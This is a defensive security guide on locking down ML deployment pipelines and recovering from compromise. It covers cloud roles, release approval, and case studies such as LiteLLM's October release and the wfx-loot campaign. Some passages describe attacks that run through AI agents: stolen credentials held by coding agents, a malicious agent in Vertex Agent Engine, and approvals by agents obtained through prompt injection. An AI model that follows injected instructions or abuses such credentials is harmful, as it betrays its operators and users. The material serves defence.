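AWS refuses anything that no policy allows, so the two denials aren't strictly necessary, but they override every permission. If someone later attaches a broader policy to fix a failed deployment, the job still won't be able to create roles or read the photographs. The last action in the first denial changes a role's trust policy, which an attacker could use to get back in after the team replaces its credentials.

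An attacker who took over this identity could redeploy an old image with a known vulnerability, or start the current one with different settings. They couldn't deploy their own image without also getting it into the production registry, because the classifier's servers can pull images only from there.

AWS can also limit which server types and networks an endpoint configuration may use, according to *Amazon SageMaker 的動作、資源和條件索引鍵*, the Chinese edition of its list of SageMaker permissions. Restricting the job to the small servers the classifier needs would stop a thief from running up a bill for large GPUs.

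Google Cloud recommends using two identities for deployments on its platform. The pipeline's identity gets limited permission to act as a separate service account, and only that account has the few permissions needed to deploy.

### Passing a role to another service

When the deployment job registers a model, it specifies which role SageMaker should give the model's servers. AWS calls this passing a role. If the job could pass any role, someone who stole the job's credentials could register a model containing malicious code, pass it a more powerful role, and have the code copy that role's credentials. AWS would refuse only if the role's trust policy didn't allow SageMaker to assume it.

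The same problem exists in other services, such as Glue, AWS's data-processing service. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* describes how someone who can edit Glue jobs and pass roles to Glue can run code with Glue's default role. That role used to have full access to every storage bucket in the account.

The classifier's policy therefore allows passing only one role, and only to one service. AWS's two references differ on whether creating an endpoint configuration also requires permission to pass a role, but this rule covers both cases.

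The serving role needs to be restricted as carefully as the deployment identity. If the servers could read the training photographs, anyone who could deploy code to them could read the photographs too, even though the deployment policy denies that access. The classifier's image already contains the weights, so its servers need permission only to read that image and write logs.

### Permission ceilings

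Some pipelines have to create roles. A permission ceiling, which AWS calls a permissions boundary, limits what those roles can do. A role can perform an action only if both its permission policy and its ceiling allow it.

Suppose a ceiling allows only SageMaker actions and reading images. If an attacker attaches `AdministratorAccess` to a role under that ceiling, the role can do those things, but it still can't read the photographs, shut down a database or create another role.

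The permissions boundary, which caps what a role can do, has to be compulsory. An AWS policy condition can let a pipeline create a role only if a specified boundary is attached. Under that rule, UNC6426's template would probably have failed, and a version that attached the boundary would have produced a much weaker role. The pipeline also must not be able to remove or edit the boundary, and the boundary should not let new roles assume older roles that have none.

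Companies can set a similar limit for whole accounts. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, suggests in its *State of Cloud Security* (2026) using one to block new access keys, so that nobody can create a standing key for convenience.

### Roles that machine-learning platforms create

A team can restrict its own deployment role and still have broad roles created by its machine-learning platform. These platforms often create roles for notebooks (interactive documents in which people run code), training jobs and model servers. The vendor doesn't know which data each customer will need, so broad default permissions prevent errors when a customer starts using the platform.

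Aqua Security found that SageMaker's quick setup created a role that could read and write files in every storage bucket in the account. To show the danger, its researchers made a malicious Hugging Face model with a Python file that SageMaker runs when it loads the model. The file used the default role to plant a backdoor in the scripts of Glue jobs. Users couldn't prevent this by turning off the Hugging Face library's setting for running a model's code, because SageMaker runs the file itself.

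The same access could let an attacker become an administrator. Companies often keep CloudFormation templates in storage, so an attacker could add an administrator role to a template and wait for someone with enough permissions to deploy it.

AWS narrowed the default storage permissions for SageMaker, Glue and a third service after Aqua Security's report, and emailed affected customers telling them to restrict their existing roles. Customers who ignored the email may still have the old, broad roles. SageMaker's default permissions also extend beyond storage. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker*, quick setup attaches a policy called `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`, which includes permissions for Cognito, the service many applications use to manage user accounts.

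Ray, an open-source framework for spreading machine-learning work across many computers, had a similar default. On AWS, it created a role with full access to all storage. Ray's developers had not replied to Aqua Security when it published its findings, so teams that use Ray on AWS should check for a role called `ray-autoscaler-v1`.

Google Cloud also offers Ray through Vertex AI. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, found that someone with the read-only Viewer role could open a command line with administrator rights on a Ray cluster's main machine. They could then take the credentials of an identity Google had attached to that machine and use them to read and write storage and databases. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team. Until Google changes the default, teams should treat permission to view these clusters as administrator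 access.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. Researchers deployed a malicious agent, took the credentials of its default identity, and could then read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google changed its documentation to explain these identities more fully. Google recommends that customers replace the default with their own service account, which leaves them to restrict its permissions.

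When a cloud platform hosts the model, a job can often call it through its own temporary login instead of a key. But new resources in Foundry, Azure's AI platform, come with long-lived keys already created, and Datadog found that 97% of organisations using Azure leave this default unchanged.

If the classifier team moved its training to SageMaker, it should create the training role itself and allow that role only to read the training set and write new weights. The notebook role needs even more care because people use notebooks to try unfamiliar models and packages. That role could read a sample of the photographs and write to a scratch folder, with no access to production.

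### Old keys and broad roles

Old keys have become more common on two of the three largest clouds, according to Datadog's data from thousands of its customer organisations. Among AWS users with an active access key, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts, it rose from about 17% to 29%. On Azure, it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%. Datadog (2025) found that 59% of AWS users, 55% of Google Cloud service accounts and 40% of Azure applications had a key more than one year old.

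Those figures cover keys used for any purpose. Datadog also looked at how organisations' GitHub Actions workflows log in to each cloud.

| Cloud | Only temporary logins through OIDC | Both | Only standing keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

The share of organisations on AWS that use only temporary logins has grown since 2024, when it was 37%, but 46% still use standing keys in at least some workflows. Those that use both may have overlooked an old credential, as Ultralytics did. The new role protects the classifier team only after someone revokes the administrator key.

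Comparable figures for over-permissive deployment roles are hard to find. Datadog observes that pipelines usually have broad deployment permissions but gives no percentage. A cloud provider's records show how old a key is, but deciding whether a role is too broad requires knowing which permissions the deployment job needs. The move towards temporary logins that Datadog measured could hide overly broad roles, since UNC6426's victim would have counted as an OIDC user.

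### Setup work and failed deployments

The most common objection is the work of finding out which permissions a deployment needs, since cloud providers have thousands. One method is to start with an almost empty role in a test account, run the deployment, and add each permission that AWS reports as missing. Another is to search the audit log for every action taken with the old key during past deployments. Google Cloud has a tool that compares the permissions an account has with those it uses and recommends removing the unused ones.

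For one pipeline like the classifier's, this is probably a day or two of work. A company with hundreds of pipelines will need much longer and should start with any that can create roles or pass them without restriction.

A narrow role will eventually block a legitimate deployment. Logs show only what the job has already done, so a role based on them may lack permissions for a rarely used step, such as rolling back to an earlier version. The team should test that step with the new role before revoking the old key.

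A refused deployment usually leaves last night's classifier running, which does little harm, though it would do more harm to a service that has to release urgent fixes. The greater risk for the classifier team is that a tired engineer attaches a broad policy to get the deployment through and forgets to remove it.

### Emergency access

Sometimes an engineer needs wide permissions immediately, for example when a faulty network rule has made production unreachable. Temporary elevation covers most of these cases. The engineer requests a more powerful role for a short period, such as an hour, a colleague approves the request, and the permissions expire automatically. Google Cloud recommends temporary elevation for infrastructure changes, with either a second approval or a time limit. It also recommends requiring a second person's authorisation to delete backups, clear logs or shut down servers.

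Temporary elevation fails if nobody is awake to approve the request or if the login system is down. Many companies therefore keep an emergency administrator account, often called a break-glass account, as a last resort. It has to work without GitHub or the company's usual login service, since an outage of either may be the emergency.

The classifier team could give the emergency account's password to one person and its hardware security key to another. Every login should alert the whole team, and the team should change the password after each use. Someone should also test the account a couple of times a year, because an untested account may not work in an emergency.

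This account is still a standing administrator credential. It is safer than the key it replaces because it never enters the pipeline, where a malicious package or workflow could copy it. Any login without a known emergency is also suspicious, whereas a thief's use of the old deployment key could easily look like another deployment.

### Infrastructure tools

Restricting permissions is hardest for tools such as Terraform and CloudFormation, which create networks, databases and roles. They couldn't do this with a role as narrow as the classifier's. Teams usually keep infrastructure changes out of the ordinary deployment pipeline and give them a separate identity and a separate repository that fewer people can change.

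The infrastructure pipeline can use a read-only identity to preview a proposed change. It gets the powerful identity only after someone has approved that change, and a mandatory limit restricts the permissions of any role it creates. During the preview, a malicious template or plug-in can still run code or read sensitive settings with the read-only identity.

The powerful identity is still an attractive target for attackers. At least one administrator must also be able to change the permission ceiling, and anyone who controls that account can remove the restrictions. Separating the two pipelines at least keeps these privileges out of the jobs that run every night and install the most third-party code.

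A company that creates new roles every day may need an infrastructure pipeline with permanent, tightly limited rights to create them. The classifier team might need a new role only twice a year, so an engineer can create it by hand during an hour of elevated access. The nightly pipeline then never needs the permission that UNC6426 exploited.

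## Requiring independent approval for a release

Even a deployment role with narrow permissions can release a new version of the classifier, so an attacker who can start a release and pass its checks can ship malware without an administrator key. Separation of duties makes this harder by requiring three different identities to write, approve and publish a change. Stealing one identity's credentials then doesn't give an attacker control of all three steps.

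Requiring two people for a release protects it only if one person can't get both people's credentials. Suppose the classifier team needs one engineer to start each release and another to approve it, but the pipeline's secrets include a GitHub token for each of them. Anyone who reads the secrets can then act as both engineers. The team can check for this kind of problem by assuming that each credential in turn has been stolen and working out which others the thief could reach.

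LiteLLM's release process would have failed this test in October 2026, seven months after TeamPCP's attack. An attacker used one leaked key to reach three engineers' GitHub accounts, which were enough to publish malware as version 1.107.0.

### The controls LiteLLM added after March

LiteLLM stopped all releases after the March compromise until it had built a new pipeline. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade press, lists the main controls:

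- Releases ran from a private repository, separate from the public source code.
- Uploads to PyPI used trusted publishing.
- Nobody could move a container image's version tag once it existed.
- The pipeline signed every image, using what LiteLLM described as a single key for all releases.
- Only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office could approve publication, after an authorised engineer had started the release.

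Dholakia and Jaff also reported removing about 6,000 open branches, to leave attackers fewer to abuse, and replacing the credentials of LiteLLM's maintainers.

The laptop was the most important control for separating duties, because a thief could copy an engineer's token from anywhere but couldn't use the laptop.

### From a leaked key to a signed release

LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers published the company's findings on 23 October in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). They trace the attack to 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that write code and open pull requests. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys that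 it needed to revoke, but it never revoked the master key.

On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to get into the platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to open pull requests, and LiteLLM had given them one from the command-line login of an owner of its GitHub organisation. Owners can change every repository in the organisation and the rules that protect them. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when the changes are made with a command-line token.

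The attacker then added workflows to branches of internal repositories and used them to collect secrets, much as Gheist did. Removing old branches earlier had helped little, because an owner's token can create new ones. The secrets included the command-line tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also got into other internal systems and searched them for more credentials, mainly keys to AI model services.

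With three identities, the attacker could make a malicious change look like ordinary teamwork. They tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a different source, but the repository's strict approval rules blocked the merge. They then used the owner's token to turn off the rules and push the change. The new source, `Berri-AI/litellm`, differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

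The release would normally have needed approval from the office laptop, but earlier that week LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. It made the change so that it could publish more often and backport bug fixes to older versions that customers still use. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The pipeline built, signed and published the malware, which was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Several container tags, including `latest`, pointed to the malicious image until 14:20. As with version 1.82.8 in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they could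 use.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected instead that the attacker had entered another internal system through a recently patched flaw and found the GitHub tokens in that system's logs. LiteLLM has since warned that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete, but news articles from that week still repeat it. Readers who rely on those articles might blame slow patching, when LiteLLM needed to revoke a key it already knew about.

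### How each control failed

| Control | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking leaked keys | Absent for the master key | The key still worked in October |
| Narrow identity for AI agents | Absent | The agents' platform held an owner's token |
| Private release repository | Bypassed | The owner's token could change it |
| Approval before a merge | Worked, then bypassed | It blocked the change until the attacker turned it off |
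| Approval from the office laptop | Relaxed | Any two engineers could approve a release that week |
| Approval by a second engineer | Worked on false input | GitHub accepted a stolen token |
| Fixed source address | Absent or ineffective | The pipeline built code from the lookalike repository |
| Trusted publishing | Worked on false input | LiteLLM's real pipeline made the upload |
| Signed images | Worked on false input | The pipeline signed a malicious image |
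| Fixed version tags | Worked, but didn't help | The attacker used a new version number |

The temporary change to the approval rule is the most striking mistake, but it probably wasn't decisive. The owner's token made the attack possible even without that change because, as Jensen and Wang point out, the attacker could have used the token to relax or remove the rule. They believe the attacker used separate accounts to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log, so the relaxed rule made the attack harder to notice.

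Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route. Giving the agents a token with narrow permissions would also have helped a lot, because the attacker could then have proposed changes but not turned off the rules for accepting them.

### Approval that a stolen token can't give

A better approval requires a person to do something that software can't do with a copied token, such as touching a hardware security key. This small device stores a private key and can be set to sign only when someone touches it. An attacker who has copied the engineer's password and every token on the engineer's computer still can't sign without the device.

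The classifier team could use such keys to approve images:

1. After the tests pass, the pipeline shows the new image's digest, its source commit and what has changed since the last release.
2. An engineer who didn't write the change checks that the team expects this release, then signs the digest by touching their security key.
3. The promotion job copies the image to the production registry only if it finds both the pipeline's signature and one from an approved engineer's security key.

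The promotion job should run in the team's cloud account, under an identity that no GitHub job can use. If it ran on GitHub, someone with an owner's token could delete the check, just as the LiteLLM attacker turned off the merge rules. No other job should be able to write to the production registry.

The approver's computer remains a weak point because malware on it could display the right digest while sending a different one to the security key. Comparing the digest on a second device before touching the key doesn't fully solve this, because the malware can still change what the key receives. The promotion job can send the signed digest to a colleague's phone and wait a few minutes before copying the image, so that the colleague can stop a release they don't recognise.

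The approver can notice a release that nobody planned, even though they can't judge the weights from a digest. The LiteLLM attacker published at about 4:40 a.m. Pacific time, and an engineer asked to approve an unexplained release at that hour would have had good reason to refuse.

Public packages are harder to protect with independent approval. PyPI's trusted publishing doesn't require a person's signature, and any approval rule is set on GitHub, where an owner can remove it. A project that publishes to PyPI therefore has to protect its owners' accounts especially well.

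### Rules for owners

GitHub can apply branch rules to owners and administrators as well as everyone else. This prevents an owner from accidentally pushing an unreviewed change, but an owner can turn the rule off. The setting is still worth using because it forces an attacker to make an extra change that others can notice.

It helps more to keep owner accounts out of daily work. Each of the classifier team's owners could write code from an ordinary account and use the owner account only to change settings in a browser, signing in with a security key. Nobody should log in to GitHub's command-line tool as an owner or give an owner's token to other software. Switching accounts is a nuisance, and the second account may cost extra, but owners shouldn't need to switch often.

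The team should also get an alert whenever someone turns off a branch rule, adds an approver or edits the release workflow. The alert has to go to a service that the GitHub organization's owners can't silence. LiteLLM learned of the malicious release about 80 minutes after publication. The merge rules were turned off before the build, so an alert about that change could have warned the company earlier.

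But an alert won't help if everyone is asleep. The promotion job could block new releases for 12 hours after any change to the release rules unless two engineers sign with their security keys. This would sometimes delay a harmless release, but the rules shouldn't change often.

Temporary exceptions need the same alert and an expiry time. If the team needs faster releases for a week, it can authorise a second person's security key. That would have given LiteLLM the extra approver it needed without letting a token replace the physical device.

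### Checking where the code came from

LiteLLM had good reason to keep its release workflow in a private repository, because developers could then change the source code but not how the company released it. But the workflow had to fetch the code from another repository. On 21 October, a check that the upload came from the official release repository would have passed, because the upload did come from there. The check also needed to cover the repository that supplied the code.

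The container image's build record listed the repository as `Berri-AI/litellm`. A person could easily overlook the hyphen, but an automatic comparison with the expected name would have caught it. It's safer to compare GitHub's permanent repository number too, as the classifier's trust policy does.

This check belongs outside the release repository, for the same reason as the approval check. The classifier's promotion job could store the expected repository number and reject any build record with a different one. It should accept only a record signed by the build service, not one that the workflow wrote itself.

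A fixed address wouldn't have stopped the attacker from using the owner's token to put malware in the real LiteLLM repository. But that change would have been public, and engineers or users might have noticed it. IT-Administrator notes that the official source tag for 1.107.0 contained no malware, so comparing the package with a clean build from that tag would have revealed the attack.

### Identities for AI agents that write code

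AI agents can do enough useful work that companies are unlikely to stop them from opening pull requests. On the day the master key leaked, LiteLLM published a post titled "How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog". Such agents need far less access than an owner has.

| Task | Agent's identity | Owner's token |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code it works on | Yes | Yes |
| Push to a new branch and open a pull request | Yes | Yes |
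| Change workflow files | No | Yes |
| Approve or merge a change | No | Yes |
| Turn off a repository's rules | No | Yes |

On GitHub, a team can create this identity as a GitHub App, an automated account with its own permissions. Its tokens last an hour and can be limited to selected repositories. A thief who copied one from the agents' platform could open a misleading pull request, but a reviewer would still have to approve it. Workflows that run on the agent's branches should have no access to secrets, because the agent can change the scripts they call.

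The platform also needs protection, because it must store the app's private key or have another way to get new tokens. Someone with the platform's master key could keep requesting tokens until the team revoked the platform's access.

Giving the agent its own account also makes the records clearer. If it works under an engineer's name, nobody can easily tell whether a commit came from the engineer, the agent or someone using stolen credentials. But a separate account also lets an engineer get around the approval rule by asking the agent for a change and then approving it. Two identities appear to be involved, although one person was behind both. Someone who stole the engineer's credentials could do the same.

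When an AI agent writes a change, the team should treat whoever instructed the agent as an author and require someone else to approve the change. An agent's review can help find mistakes, but it shouldn't count as the required approval, because an attacker might obtain that approval through prompt injection.

### What LiteLLM changed after October

Jensen and Wang say LiteLLM began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside vendors, even those it had no evidence the attacker had reached. This should have invalidated the owner's token and any other forgotten keys like the one from May. On 30 October, LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which explains why the March measures failed and what the company had changed or committed to change.

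LiteLLM's later announcements and releases mostly show changes to signing and the release schedule. The company replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and switched to keyless signing on 15 November. On 2 November, it announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term-support version. Later that month, it reported that Trail of Bits had helped harden its software.

Users can now check that an image came from a specific workflow. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a 4 December release, which require a signature from the release workflow on the main branch of `BerriAI/project-releaser`. This protects against a stolen signing key, but it probably wouldn't have exposed the October malware, because the attacker had taken over LiteLLM's release repository and used its real release process. The signature check verifies which repository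 ran the release, but doesn't by itself verify where that repository got the code.

An outsider can't tell from these signatures whether approval again requires the office laptop, whether an owner can override the rules, or what LiteLLM's agents may do on GitHub. A business that depends on LiteLLM could reasonably ask the company about all three.

### Urgent fixes and small teams

LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule because the rule slowed useful work. If people can approve releases only from one laptop, a fix may have to wait until someone reaches the office. Backports add to the delay because they require more releases, each needing approval. LiteLLM announced in June that it would focus support on its four most recent stable versions, so a fix for all four could require four releases.

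The team can avoid much of this delay by giving several engineers, ideally in different time zones, their own security keys and having one of them review all four releases together. Each extra key is another device a thief could steal, but stealing one is still much harder than copying a token. In an emergency, the team can shorten its code review but still require the approver to touch their key, which takes seconds once they are available.

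Approval will still cause some delay, which can be dangerous when the release fixes a serious flaw. When LiteLLM announced a private registry in October, it explained that AI agents can use a public fix to work out how to attack people who haven't installed it. LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. This gives the first recipients time to upgrade, but everyone else stays vulnerable for longer if attackers already know about a flaw.

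Withdrawing a bad release should require fewer people than publishing one. PyPI had frozen the malicious LiteLLM package by 13:23 UTC, but the container images stayed up for almost another hour while the company woke the people with access to the container registry. Any engineer on duty should be able to block a release, even if restoring it takes two people. An attacker could misuse this permission to interrupt the service, but that is usually less harmful than distributing malware.

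The classifier team, by contrast, releases a model every night. Requiring a touch for each one would mean about 30 approvals a month, mostly for new weights that nobody can usefully read, and engineers would soon approve them without looking. Holding each model until 9 a.m. would at least avoid waking anyone, and a delay of a few hours is acceptable for a model that classifies product photographs.

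The team could instead release a nightly model automatically if its code, workflow and packages match the last release that a person approved. This is probably the better choice for a product-photo classifier, as long as the promotion job also checks the model's accuracy. Someone who altered the training photographs could still get a backdoored model released, so a team whose model makes medical or financial decisions should be more willing to accept the extra approvals.

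A project with one maintainer can't have independent approval. A security key still helps, because someone who steals the maintainer's token can't use that token to approve a release. The maintainer can also add a day's delay between approval and publication, with an alert to their phone, so they have time to cancel a release they didn't start. A maintainer of a related project may be willing to act as the second reviewer for changes to the release workflow. That person would need to be available for urgent fixes, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer.

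## Detecting a compromise and recovering from it

An attacker who gets past the approval rules can remove most of the evidence within a minute. A team that looks only at its current code and run history may then conclude that nothing happened. Even a team that knows its secrets were stolen may replace them but leave the attacker another way in. Both problems arose in the wfx-loot campaign of November 2026.

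### Probes in 61,764 repositories

On 10 November, an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials began opening pull requests titled "docs: dependency audit notes". Each one added a harmless file of notes solely to test whether the credential could write to the repository. The security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and probes in 61,764 repositories. According to Help Net Security, 10,431 of the pull requests went to repositories that the account didn't own but could write to.

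StepSecurity found that GitHub had issued some of the tokens to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company, as Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reported. Such a token lets the app act as the user who connected it. A developer who deleted all their personal access tokens could easily overlook the app's token.

When a probe succeeded, the attacker often added a shell script of about 1,500 lines. SafeDep found malicious commits on the main branches of 8,093 public repositories in just under 40 hours, according to the Russian-language article *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). The attacker edited an existing workflow in 7,309 of them. In another 771, the script ran when someone installed the project's npm package, so it could also reach developers' computers.

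The script collected pipeline secrets, cloud credentials and AI-service keys. It also copied the source code, the last 100 commits and recent workflow artifacts, which could include a model file.

Aikido first counted 1,806 repositories that had run the script and lost credentials, then raised the count to 1,835, the figure in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Cybernews later reported about 1,970 confirmed cases. These counts are minimums because researchers could see only public repositories and the attacker deleted the runs.

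Accounts hit by GhostAction in October were about 1,000 times more likely than others to appear in wfx-loot, although Aikido thinks different attackers were responsible. In more than 100 repositories, the new script was added to workflow files that GhostAction had planted and nobody had removed.

### Why the repository looks clean

A build agent downloads its own copy of the code when a job starts, so the attacker can restore the original files while the script is still running. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* reports that the malicious commit lasted about 50 seconds in one project and four minutes in another. The attacker then deleted the workflow run, which also deleted its log.

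On the main branch, the malicious commit and the commit that reverts it usually remain in the history under dull titles such as "ci: refresh build cache". If the attacker used a temporary branch and then deleted both the branch and the workflow run, the only visible trace may be a gap in the run numbers. GitHub numbers a workflow's runs in order, so run 412 followed by run 414 means someone deleted run 413. If the deleted run was the latest, the gap appears only after the next run.

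Searching for the attacker's servers isn't reliable either. In a sample of 200 malicious commits, about 20% sent the data only through the messaging service Telegram.

### What survives new secrets

The script also used the stolen credentials to create new ways into the victim's cloud accounts, which would stay open even if the team replaced every secret on its list.

| Change the attacker made | Why new secrets don't help | Repair |
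|---|---|---|
| New long-lived AWS key | The key isn't on the team's list | Delete the key |
| AWS trust policy that accepts any AWS account | The attacker logs in from their own account | Restore the policy and end open sessions |
| Federated credential on an Azure application | Azure accepts an identity token from the repository's workflows | Delete the credential |

Federated credentials are Azure's version of an OIDC trust rule. The attacker created some with names beginning with `wfx-ci-`, which could be mistaken for part of the team's own pipeline. To use one, the attacker needs to run a workflow in the compromised repository again, so they could regain access to the cloud account months later by stealing one more developer token.

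### Signs worth an alert

| Sign | Log that shows it | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| New or edited workflow on any branch | GitHub's push events | A developer's ordinary change |
| Deleted run or gap in run numbers | GitHub's audit log; saved run records | Someone tidying up |
| Package or image from a failed or missing run | Registry's upload log, compared with run records | An urgent upload by hand |
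| Deployment role used from an unexpected branch or network | Cloud login records (CloudTrail on AWS) | A rented agent's new address |
| New cloud key, role or trust rule | Cloud audit log; for Azure applications, Microsoft Entra's audit log | A planned change |
| Weights read by an unfamiliar identity | Storage access log | A new evaluation job |

The workflow alert should also cover scripts that workflows call. In one Nextcloud repository, the wfx-loot attacker added the malicious code to an existing update script. TanStack's malicious packages would have set off the publication alert.

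Cloud logs can also reveal an attack that no longer appears in GitHub's records. In the Gheist campaign, the attackers planted branches with names beginning with `ci-sync-`. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports Wiz's advice to search cloud logs for logins from those branches, because such a login proves that the workflow ran. Searching by branch name won't find logins from jobs that use a GitHub environment, because their default subject claim omits the branch.

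Moved tags need a separate check because force-moving a tag leaves no event in GitHub Archive, a public record of GitHub activity (Proulx, 2026, *20 Days Later*). A team can save the commit behind each tag it depends on and verify daily that the tag still points to that commit.

### How well detection works

Few measured results exist for pipeline intrusions. Elastic, which sells search and security software, released a detector that checks pipeline changes for more than 50 suspicious patterns and then has a language model judge them. Elastic supplies 19 malicious and four harmless examples but gives no false-alarm rate, and four harmless examples are far too few to estimate one. The detector examines only pull requests and pushes to protected branches, so it would miss a workflow like Gheist's on a new, unprotected branch.

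*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) presents a scanner that finds vulnerable workflows before an attack but does not detect whether anyone has exploited them. It examined 13,392 workflows that use AI agents and gave 519 warnings, of which 496 were for exploitable vulnerabilities and 23 (4.4%) were false alarms.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tested a system that looks for unusual behaviour to detect stolen cloud credentials and other attacks. It detected 1,160 of 1,275 simulated attacks (91%), including 322 of 350 credential thefts. Detection fell to 84% when the attacker imitated the user's normal behaviour. A detector that catches most attacks can still be impractical if it raises many false alarms. If a company's systems make 5,000 harmless requests a day and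 the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to investigate 50 false alerts a day.

The classifier team can do better with exact rules because its pipeline is so regular. One job uses the deployment role once a night, so any other use warrants a phone call. Exact rules still give some false alarms. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) tested a rule in the installer pnpm that rejects a release if the evidence of how it was published has weakened. Most of the popular packages that failed did so because of a single security backport.

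Another option is a decoy, such as a fake weights file that no job uses. Any access to it would suggest a compromise, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) relies on the same idea. The team would have to exclude its backup and scanning tools from the alerts.

### Logs the pipeline can't delete

Anyone with the classifier's administrator key can switch off the cloud's logging, and an owner of the GitHub organisation can delete runs. The team should therefore keep copies of the logs in a separate cloud account with its own administrators, in storage where nobody can edit or erase them until a set date. The pipeline should be able to add records there but not read or delete them. The team should also get an alert if records stop arriving.

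The store needs:

- every push, with the names of the changed files, and every workflow run with its number, result and log;
- GitHub's and the cloud's audit logs;
- uploads to and downloads from the registry;
- reads and writes of the training set and weights;
- outbound connections from the build agents;
- the digest of each training set, model and image, recorded as soon as a job produces it.

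A program that collects records every hour will miss a run that lasts a minute. GitHub can instead send a message, called a webhook, for each push and run as it happens. The run's log may still disappear before anyone copies it, but the team will know the run happened. Few people should be able to read the saved logs, because they may contain secrets that GitHub failed to mask.

It is sensible to keep them for at least a year. LiteLLM's leaked key went unused for 136 days, and the Gheist attackers, whom Wiz tracked from September, had tokens from the March attack on Trivy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that some participants in an industry meeting wanted to keep all build data for a project's whole life, which takes a lot of storage. The team could keep only the digests and run records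 that long, since they take up almost no space.

### Aqua Security's incomplete recovery

On 27 February 2026, an attacker took secrets from a Trivy workflow, including a token that could write to repositories across Aqua Security's open-source organisation. Proulx first reported that Aqua never replaced this token, but corrected the article after Adnan Khan noticed that a scheduled job using the token failed six times in a row from 28 February and worked again on 1 March. This pattern is consistent with Aqua revoking the old token before giving the job a new one.

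Aqua replaced credentials over a few days rather than all at once, and the attacker "could have used a valid token" to copy the new secrets, according to Aqua's statement in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Suppose a thief holds keys A and B, each of which gives access to the pipeline's secrets. When the team replaces A on Monday, the thief uses B to read the new A. The team replaces B on Tuesday, but the thief uses the new A to read the new B and so still has both keys after the team has replaced them.

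Aqua's wording doesn't make clear whether this happened. Aqua also describes its replacement of credentials as "not fully comprehensive", so the attacker may simply have kept one that Aqua missed. Proulx found that Aqua had not replaced the key it had used since 2019 to sign Trivy's Linux packages. That key wouldn't have let the attacker back into GitHub, but the attacker could have used it to make a malicious package look genuine.

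The recovery after 19 March also went wrong. Aqua says it contained that attack at 20:38 UTC, but the malicious `trivy-action` tags stayed available until about 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attacker returned, made internal repositories public and uploaded two malicious images. Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* lists the images as available for about ten hours.

The attacker also deleted the GitHub discussion where people were coordinating their response to the February theft. When someone opened a new one, 47 accounts filled it with generic praise within 12 seconds. A team should agree in advance on a place to talk that doesn't depend on its GitHub accounts.

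### The order of the response

1. **Stop jobs and publishing.** Each new job gives the attacker another chance to read secrets or ship malware. During the Trivy attack, the Apache Software Foundation disabled a whole class of third-party actions and warned that builds might fail, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident*.
2. **Preserve the logs.** The later steps destroy evidence. The team should disconnect a reused build agent from the network but leave it switched on, because malware may exist only in its memory.
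3. **Cut the entry credential.** This means suspending the stolen account, ending its sessions and removing the apps connected to it. Otherwise the attacker can undo the next steps.
4. **Revoke everything reachable together.** The list includes every secret the affected workflows could have read, even if nobody has misused it.
5. **Remove cloud footholds.** The team compares keys, roles and trust rules with a copy saved before the attack. It also ends temporary logins, which can otherwise keep working until they expire.
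6. **Rebuild agents and caches.** If a malicious container could control the host's container software, Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advises treating the whole host as compromised. The team should also delete every cache, since it can't trace which job saved each entry.
7. **Withdraw artifacts.** This covers everything the pipeline produced since the attacker got in, until someone has checked it.
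8. **Rebuild from a known source.** Only now should the pipeline get new secrets. The team picks a commit from before the attack and reviews every later change.
9. **Notify users.** They need the affected versions, the times, the digests of safe versions, and a list of what to revoke.

Aqua's mistake was to issue new secrets while an old one still worked. Revoking a credential early doesn't cause this problem, so if an alert shows a thief using an administrator key, the team should disable it immediately. Waiting to issue new credentials until the old ones are revoked causes an outage, which may last a day. A hospital or a bank might need a separate, clean pipeline for urgent releases during the outage.

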